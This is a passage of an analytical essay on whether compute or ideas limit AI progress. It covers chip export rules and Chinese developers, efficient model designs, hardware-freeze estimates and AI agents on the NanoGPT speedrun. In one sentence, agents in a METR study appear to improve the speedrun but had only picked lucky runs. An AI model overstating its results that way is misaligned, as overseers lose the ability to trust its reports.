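At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H100s deliver about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 70 days, roughly half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The same chips would need about a year to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The licensing threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese developer can still rent small separate clusters for experiments, but it can't rent enough for a competitive final training run unless the supplier gets a licence.

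### The delays reported in November 2026

Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, wrote that Zhipu had delayed its GLM releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026) instead cites a person familiar with the matter, who said GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Zhipu had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Reuters mentions the chip rule only as something that could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

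The rule is also unlikely to have caused the original delay. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres already renting chips to Chinese customers had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. Some suppliers and customers reacted sooner, though. Reuters cites a report that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can use.

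Moonshot's planning is better evidence that chips matter. The company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. If Moonshot lacked only ideas, losing access to chips wouldn't change its schedule. However, this is one anonymous source's forecast of the worst case, and Moonshot is already looking for chips to rent in Europe.

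For China as a whole, the loss might be much smaller. Suppose Chinese developers lost the whole quarter of their capacity that is overseas. If effective compute at the frontier grows 40-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation about distillation, then having three-quarters as much compute puts a developer back by

ln(4/3) / ln(40) ≈ 0.08 years

or about a month. The rule hurts Moonshot much more than that because Moonshot depends so heavily on renting.

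### The nine-month estimate

The Tom's Hardware estimate that the lag could grow to nine months is poorly supported, because the article offers no calculation either time it gives the figure. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Its opening paragraph says that developments in the AI industry and in export rules could widen the gap to as much as nine months. A later sentence gives the same figure for a scenario in which limits on distillation slow Chinese developers further.

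The only measurement close to a nine-month lag is Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in cybersecurity. That finding covers only one field, and open-weight models were already about that far behind on long cybersecurity tasks before the new rule. In early December, Raschka's index still put the best Chinese model only three months behind. A nine-month lag in 2027 is quite possible, but the article's prediction is a guess and shouldn't be counted as evidence.

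### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek is the clearest reported case of hardware slowing a trailing developer. In August 2025, Semafor reported that the company had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. The type of chip and its software contributed to the delay at least as much as the number of chips.

Most of what we know about DeepSeek's hardware since then comes from leaked records of a meeting in May 2026 between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. The company has not confirmed that they are genuine. However, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests that the records are not a complete forgery.

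ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang reckoned that four of them equal one Nvidia chip, according to OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. At that ratio, the allotment would be worth about 4,000 Nvidia chips. He didn't say whether he meant training a model or running one, which matters because Huawei planned a separate version of the 950 for training, due only at the end of 2026. That version performs 2 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, performs 35 × 10^15 on dense workloads, a ratio of about 17 to one that makes Liang's estimate look optimistic for that chip.

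There seems to be no good public figure for how much money or time DeepSeek spends training on Huawei's chips. The widely quoted $5.6 million from its V3 report covers almost 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s and leaves out earlier research. According to the leaked minutes, using DeepSeek's own programming language on Huawei hardware reduces performance by only 1–2%, and the main constraint is Huawei's production capacity. DeepSeek does not seem to rely on Huawei yet. In the minutes, Liang said that larger internet companies need Huawei's chips more, since DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry.

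### What the developers say limits them

Liang, the founder of DeepSeek, has blamed chip shortages for years. In a July 2024 interview, six months before R1, he said that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). Although DeepSeek is best known for efficiency, he also estimated that the best Chinese methods needed four times as much compute as the best methods elsewhere to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training and another factor of two to data.

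When Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, its chief executive said the company had enough computing power for the time being and didn't need to buy more chips, according to Ta Nea. But at a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening". Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* reports that speakers named limited resources and export controls as key constraints.

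Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, was more specific at the same event. He said OpenAI devotes a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, "whereas we are stretched thin", because serving customers uses up most of Alibaba's resources. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* puts the American infrastructure advantage at one to two orders of magnitude. Comparisons of final training runs don't include the research compute Lin says Alibaba lacks. This shortage also makes the compute view and the ideas view harder to separate, since a developer that can't run experiments will have trouble finding out which of its ideas work.

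Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes leaked minutes in which Liang attributes "all the differences" in talent, model capabilities and applications to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and has about a twentieth of their computing power.

We can check whether those two numbers fit together. If DeepSeek's methods were exactly as good as the leaders', a twentieth of the compute would put it behind by

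ln(20) / ln(40) ≈ 0.81 years

or about ten months. With efficiency growing threefold a year instead of tenfold, effective compute grows 12-fold and the answer is about 14 months. Liang's own figures therefore don't require DeepSeek to have better methods than the leaders, and they don't leave much for anyone to infer about unused capability. The lag of around six months in the published indices would require some other advantage. Either Liang is too gloomy or the indices are too kind, and the results on private tests and long tasks suggest that it's at least partly the indices.

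Liang also had a reason to stress chips, since he was asking investors for money to buy them. Other parts of the meeting suggest that compute wasn't DeepSeek's only constraint. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates a partial transcript, in which Liang says the main gap in post-training is high-quality data labelled by experts. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it. At one point he says the company can't afford as much of this data as American companies buy, and at another that the limit is time, not money or chips, because Chinese developers started later. He also says that exploratory research needs very few chips, and "what it needs is ideas".

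### Designs that save compute

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that the shortage pushed Chinese developers to invent efficient designs. DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* is probably the best example. When a model writes, its attention mechanism compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. In the usual design, each layer has multiple attention heads that make these comparisons in parallel, and each head keeps its own keys and values.

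DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so the usual design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek stores a single compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads, and 64 more that record the token's position. V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes for each number, so one token takes

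(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

DeepSeek's 2025 paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* compares this with two other open-weight models, which save memory in a simpler way by having several heads share the same keys and values:

| Model | Memory per token | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |

An H800 has 80 GB of memory, so the difference determines how many long conversations a cluster can handle at once. For a company like Alibaba, which uses most of its chips to serve customers, the memory saved could free a good deal of hardware for research. But the saving comes when a model answers, and it does little to reduce the FLOP needed for pre-training.

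Most of the reduction in V3's training compute comes from its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. According to the same paper, training takes 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. V3 therefore needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama, and it scores 5 points higher on Epoch's index.

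DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In tests on smaller models, this changed the loss by less than 0.25%. But over the whole run, DeepSeek got no more work out of each chip than Meta did with ordinary 16-bit training. V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 2.8 million chip-hours comes to about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a third of the H800's top 16-bit speed. Meta reported 38–43% of the H100's top 16-bit speed for Llama 3.1 405B. The faster arithmetic may only have made up for time lost elsewhere, for example in moving data between experts over the H800's slower connections.

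It is hard to say whether scarcity caused these inventions. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources. However, latent attention began as one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months getting it to work. ChinaTalk's translation also describes DeepSeek as the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, so it had more chips than its peers. Researchers at Google, who had plenty of hardware, published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017.

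Chinese developers still pursue large models despite their efficient designs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Zhipu planned about 3 trillion for GLM-5.5. When that model was late, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, but this has not been independently confirmed. If independent tests on private questions did confirm it, the result would be much better evidence for the scarcity argument than anything DeepSeek did in 2024.

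### Why the lag hasn't clearly grown

The chip export controls are four years old, and the lag of open-weight models has not obviously increased. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and finds that open-weight models took about half as long in each new period to match its first closed model. An open-weight model took eight and a half months to match o1-preview. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

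That looks bad for the compute view, but it is worth working out how large an effect we should have expected. Suppose the controls had frozen followers' training compute while the leaders' grew fourfold a year, and better methods had spread to everyone. The lag would then have grown by

ln(4) / ln(40) ≈ 0.38 years

or four and a half months, every year. In fact, DeepSeek tripled its training compute in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro. At that rate the lag should have grown by only about two months a year, and a change in Epoch's matching rule moves the result by as much as that.

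Even two months may be too high an estimate for the years before 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the leaders improved mostly without much larger training runs, so the amount of compute that a follower with a limited cluster had to match hardly grew. If the leaders have since returned to much larger runs, the shortage should hurt followers more from now on.

We also don't know how short of chips the followers were, which makes the effect of a shortage hard to estimate. When ChinaTalk published its translation, the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. But the leaked minutes give the equivalent of about 20,000 in 2026, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

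A larger lag in late 2026 or 2027 would be just as hard to interpret. The leaders tightened their defences against distillation in the same months as the chip rule. An anonymous source told Reuters that this had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Cloutier and colleagues find that the leaders also sped up, with OpenAI and Anthropic together releasing a model every 51 days on average in the latest period, compared with every 120 days in the one before. A follower that keeps its old pace will fall further behind leaders who improve faster. Artificial Analysis also changed its tests in October, which immediately widened the gap on its main index.

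A cleaner test would compare Chinese developers with one another. Better defences against distillation, faster progress by the leading developers and harder tests affect all of them, but the rental rule mainly affects those that train on rented chips abroad. If Moonshot's releases slow to one a year while developers with their own clusters keep to their schedules, the cause is probably compute. Better defences against distillation are the more likely explanation if they all slow down. The first such evidence will come from Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 in 2027.

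### American open-weight developers

American companies don't make the best open-weight models, even though they can buy chips that Chinese developers can't, so compute alone doesn't explain who leads. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months further behind the closed frontier in early December 2026 than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer rents its chips.

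The comparison is less damaging to the compute view than it seems, because a company may use only some of its chips to train a particular model. Raschka's gallery of models appears to list Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters with 55 billion active, about half the 104 billion active parameters of Kimi K3. If Amazon and Moonshot used similar amounts of training data, Ergo took about half as much compute as K3. When effective compute grows 40-fold a year, it doubles in just over two months, which is most of the gap. This is only a rough estimate of how much of the gap size could explain, because neither company's training data is public and K3.1 Pro may have had a lot of further training.

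Amazon may not have tried as hard. It sells access to other companies' models and is a major investor in Anthropic, so it doesn't need Ergo to be the best, whereas Moonshot's and Zhipu's open-weight models are their flagship products. Copying may also matter, since an American company that distilled Claude or GPT without permission would be much easier to sue.

Meta is better evidence against the view that compute alone explains capability, because it used large amounts of compute to train Llama, its flagship. Alibaba and DeepSeek matched or passed Llama 3.1 405B within months, with a fraction of its training compute. Cloutier and colleagues describe Meta's next large release, Llama 4 Maverick, as a setback for open models after R1. Meta had more chips than Alibaba's Qwen team or DeepSeek, but it fell behind both because their model design and data were better.

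## Estimating progress if hardware stopped growing

Meta's experience suggests that compute can't make up for weak methods. We can separately make a rough estimate of how much better methods could raise the frontier without more compute. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, and some of that rise would continue if training compute stopped growing.

### The share of progress that survives a freeze

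Suppose capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, E = A × C. If efficiency A grows a-fold a year and training compute C grows c-fold, each year adds log(a) + log(c) to the logarithm of E. Freezing C removes log(c), so the share of progress that survives is

share = log(a) / (log(a) + log(c))

With c = 5, the rate on Epoch's trends page, and a = 10, Ho's best guess, the share is 1/(1 + 0.70), or 59%. The best score would then rise by about 9 points a year instead of 15. The table gives the result for other values:

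| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Share surviving if c = 5 | Points a year | Share surviving if c = 2 | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% | 4.5 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 3-fold | 41% | 6 | 61% | 9 |
| 10-fold | 59% | 9 | 77% | 11.5 |
| 50-fold | 71% | 11 | 85% | 13 |

Because the surviving share depends on logarithms, the wide disagreement about a matters less than one might expect. Raising a from 2-fold to 50-fold a year only slightly more than doubles the share. With a = 10, a freeze would return the frontier to roughly its pace before April 2024, when the best score rose by about 8 points a year.

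The columns for c = 2 are included because the final runs of the best models may have grown much more slowly than fivefold a year. GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out 2.4 years earlier, so compute grew only 1.6-fold a year between them. If the best models' final runs have not grown at all since 2025, then log(c) is zero and freezing their size would not slow progress. If the forum guesses about far larger runs in 2026 are right, the columns for c = 5 are more accurate.

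The calculation needs all of these assumptions:

- Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, however capable the model already is.
- Better methods save the same proportion of compute in runs of every size.
- The 15 points a year came entirely from better methods and larger final runs. Any part that came from longer answers needed inference compute, which a hardware freeze would also limit.
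- Developers can't enlarge their final runs by taking chips from other work.
- Efficiency keeps improving a-fold a year without more hardware.

If gains depend on scale, the second assumption is false and the table is too optimistic, because those gains stop growing when C stops growing. The last assumption is the most doubtful and the most important.

### A check that doesn't need a

Because a is so uncertain, it helps to get at the answer without it. Let k be the number of index points that ten times more compute buys. Growth in compute then contributes k × log₁₀(c) points a year, and what remains after a freeze is

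15 − k × log₁₀(c)

Judging from GPT-4.5 and the Llama 3.1 models, k is 8 or 9. With k = 9 and c = 5, a freeze would leave 15 − 6.3 = 8.7 points a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a much higher k of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute (6.5 for each 2.72-fold increase), which would leave only 15 − 10.5 = 4.5 points a year.

The steeper slope comes from a regression across many models, which may attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The Llama comparison is less affected by this problem because the models share a training recipe, so the higher figure deserves more weight. Either way, the result of the check falls within the range in the table.

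### Where the research compute goes

A real hardware freeze would stop the growth of both final training runs and the research compute used to find better methods.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, which relied on projections for the last months of the year. Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, which is most of the estimated total for all final runs.

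The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers and found that final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

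Denain and Wu expected followers to spend relatively less on experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax fits that expectation, but its figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

Much of this spending is hard to avoid, because some methods are useful only in a large model. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives the examples of training on human feedback and training models to reason. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of them. A company has to test such methods on a large model, and OpenAI's whole $5 billion would have paid for only about a dozen runs the size of GPT-4.5, at $400 million each.

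If hardware stopped growing, a developer could still enlarge its final training runs by using compute that now goes to experiments. If final runs take a tenth of its compute, the next one could be up to ten times larger without any new chips. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that would equal about seven months of progress at the recent pace. But the developer would have to stop nearly all its experiments, and it could make this gain only once.

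### How much a freeze would slow the search for methods

The efficiency gains in the table occurred while research budgets were growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It would be surprising if *a* stayed the same once those budgets stopped growing.

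*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to estimate the slowdown. It treats research effort as a mixture of staff and compute, each weighted by its share of spending. Both inputs have grown about threefold a year, so research effort has too. In the model, the logarithm of *a* is proportional in the long run to the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort.

Now suppose salaries are a third of the cost, which is an estimate the paper cites for training models, and compute is the rest. If the chips stop growing while staff numbers keep tripling, research effort grows by

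3^(1/3) ≈ 1.44-fold a year

which is a third of its former growth on a logarithmic scale. An efficiency gain of tenfold a year would therefore fall towards 10^(1/3), or about 2.2-fold, and a gain of threefold would fall towards 1.4-fold. With c = 5, the best score would then rise by only 2 or 3 points a year, well below anything in the table.

This would take time, because researchers would still have the same clusters and could keep making discoveries at close to the old rate for a while. The spending shares are also rough, and staff numbers can't triple forever. But the result shows how much the simple formula leaves out. Using 59% as the share of progress that would survive means assuming that a bigger research cluster doesn't speed up discovery.

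### Can researchers replace compute?

That estimate also assumes that researchers and compute can replace each other to a middling degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The quantity they wanted is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which describes how readily companies swap one input for another when relative prices change. They fitted

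ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, however many researchers a company adds.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. The regression gives σ = 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes.

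Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is research compute divided by training compute. Frontier models kept getting bigger, so each of these experiments took more operations every year. The price of an operation fell, but the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers are useless without experiments to run.

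The answer therefore depends on whether an experiment on a small model is as useful as one on a big model, and the regression can't show which is true. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain, since a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89.

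However, the pessimistic version is less bad for progress during a freeze than it looks, because it measures experiments relative to the size of the frontier run, which would stop growing. A company with enough compute for three near-frontier experiments this year would still have enough for three next year, though adding more researchers, human or AI, would achieve little. Whitfill and Wu are concerned with whether AI systems doing research could set off a very rapid improvement in software. A shortage of experiments would hinder that much more than it would hinder progress at the old pace.

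### Would anyone have found the ideas without cheaper compute?

A more basic objection is that the formula splits past progress into two parts that were never separate. A commenter raised it on the 2023 post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, which had used evidence from image classifiers to argue that better methods were overtaking larger training runs as a source of progress. Researchers can run a modern method with an old compute budget and measure how much compute it saves. According to the commenter, this doesn't show that anyone would have invented the method if computers had not improved.

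The commenter gives three reasons. Researchers who are short of compute spend their time on hand-made tweaks with no lasting value. They lack the compute for the trial and error that a published paper leaves out. And if they have a good idea, they test it at such a small scale that nobody believes the result. The commenter then imagines that hardware had stopped improving in 2011, when graphics cards held 3 GB of memory, and asks whether we would still have got GPT-4, only later. Another commenter says that DeepMind tried about 17 configurations of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, before one worked, and might have given up if each had cost twice as much.

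I find this convincing about the past, but its implications for a hardware freeze today are less clear. In 2011, a researcher with one graphics card couldn't have run a modern language model, whereas the leading developers' current clusters can run enormous numbers of experiments at the scales where most past methods were first tested. Under a freeze, the shortage would be in experiments at or above the present frontier, which nobody has explored yet.

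Under a long freeze, researchers would also look harder for methods suited to a fixed compute budget, which they have had little reason to develop so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past methods favoured large runs partly because everyone expected larger runs. Ho is more doubtful. He doesn't rule out large gains at constant training compute, but he thinks they are probably hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them.

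### The NanoGPT speedrun

The closest thing to a fixed-hardware experiment is a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model, starting from a design with 124 million parameters, on a fixed dataset of web text called FineWeb. Whoever reaches a loss of 3.28 on unseen text fastest wins, and the code behind each record is public.

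| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the stall in the first half of 2025 and the recovery that followed. The June time comes from a post by Wang (2026). The same eight chips now complete the training run 35 times faster than in May 2024.

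Most of that speedup came at the start. Contestants cut the time 15-fold in the first eight months and only about 2.3-fold in the next seventeen, or 1.8-fold a year. Early on, switching to a newly released software library for attention could cut the time by 30%. By May 2026, three Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments before finding a change that saved 0.6 seconds, or 0.7% (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

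The gains haven't kept shrinking, though. In July, METR (2026) found that the average percentage gain per record had held steady since January 2025. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed wage, and that this hadn't risen much either. METR found the stability somewhat surprising, because one would expect the easy improvements to run out. The estimate of working time is very rough, but it mildly supports the view that progress would continue on fixed hardware.

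The source of the gains matters more for the argument about headroom. In April, METR (2026) classified the competition's first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ideas another 3-fold, and ideas invented during the competition only 1.6-fold. Nearly all the early records used imported or adapted ideas. Existing methods could therefore speed up training a great deal, but only because the starting point was a plain copy of a 2019 model that used few of them. A leading developer presumably already uses most of them, so its position is closer to that of the contestants since 2025.

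The speedrun only partly freezes hardware, because its rules fix the hardware for the record run but let contestants use as many chips as they like to test ideas. Testing is also cheap. At $2 per chip-hour, a record run costs about 35 cents, while a run the size of GPT-4.5 costs about a billion times as much. Unlike anyone at the frontier, a contestant can test a hundred ideas in an afternoon and know by the evening which of them work at full scale.

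### How well a small model represents the frontier

Some of the speedrun's results do carry over to larger models. An early record introduced Muon, a new optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of data. Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, and Zhipu used it to train GLM-4.5. Both models are thousands of times larger than the one in the speedrun.

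Muon may not be typical. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach reports that the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the innovations not to work in larger models. Some tricks, such as a learning rate tuned for the competition's model, may work only at that size. When contestants applied the improvements to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar but slightly smaller. That model is still tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence either way.

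The rules also exclude much of what has driven recent progress. Contestants can't change the data, add reinforcement learning or let the model reason at length, and the limit on active parameters stops them from trying a larger model trained for less time. The score is a loss, so the competition doesn't measure whether a model can write a working program.

Gundlach estimates that the operations needed to train a model like GPT-2 fell 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, with data and model size held constant. This is close to what he found in earlier experiments at about the same scale. A rough allowance for better data raises the estimate to 2.2-fold a year. He also finds that nearly all of the speedrun's progress came from doing fewer operations, with better use of the chips adding only about 10%.

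With a 1.6-fold rate and c = 5, the freeze formula implies that 23% of progress would remain, or about 3.4 points a year. I would treat this as a low estimate for the methods it covers, because the 1.6-fold rate leaves out data and everything after pre-training. Unlike the tenfold figure, the 1.6-fold rate was measured.

### AI agents as researchers

AI systems that do research could change these estimates, because a developer can run more of them without hiring anyone. They already contribute a little. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a way to cut a language model's training time by 1%.

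The speedrun lets us compare AI agents with people. By April 2026, four records had each been credited to both an AI agent and a human. METR judged the ideas in these records shallow to moderate, though they were similar to those in the average recent human record. One agent, Station, found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a mistake people had missed for months.

In its July study, METR had agents work on their own from a speedrun record of 85.56 seconds, with 32 H100s available for experiments in each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR retested them, because the agents had only picked lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR's estimates of the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person ranged from zero to $3,000. The agents found a few cheap gains quickly and then nearly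 stopped. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the total human effort on the speedrun at around $250,000, so the agents' share was small.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of these runs. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, but we would expect such a high share if automated research needs a lot of compute beyond what the AI itself uses.

Newer agents do better with more compute. The company Prime Intellect tested them on a separate track of the speedrun, where contestants mainly change the optimizer and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. In a later comparison of 18 models, Prime Intellect's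 *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 needed 2,726 steps, about 9% below the human record. The open-weight Kimi K3 matched the earlier result of 2,930.

An AI system from a developer called Recursive set the main track's June record of 77.3 seconds, improving on the previous best by 3%. METR's study included none of these newer systems, so its low budgets are probably out of date. But the task suits agents unusually well, because the computer can check every idea within minutes.

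### Could automated research sustain itself on fixed hardware?

If better models speed up research enough, progress could accelerate even with no new chips and no new staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out the condition for this. Three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per 2.72-fold gain in efficiency) > 1

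The paper puts the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It estimates the last number at 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The paper estimates that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it relies on the engineers' own impressions. Below the threshold, progress on fixed inputs would slow as improvements got harder to find.

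However, the threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the paper's 9%. If we also use the flatter slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the threshold rises to 12%. The paper adds that the gain per point has probably been increasing as models improve.

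The condition also assumes that smarter models can turn their ideas into results on the same hardware. AI models doing research use chips that experiments also need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but didn't give the starting share. On a growing cluster, such an increase needn't reduce the compute available for other work, but on a fixed one it would leave less for experiments. Efforts to model automated research haven't established how serious this constraint is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), one of the most recent, leaves shortages of both training and experimental compute to future work.
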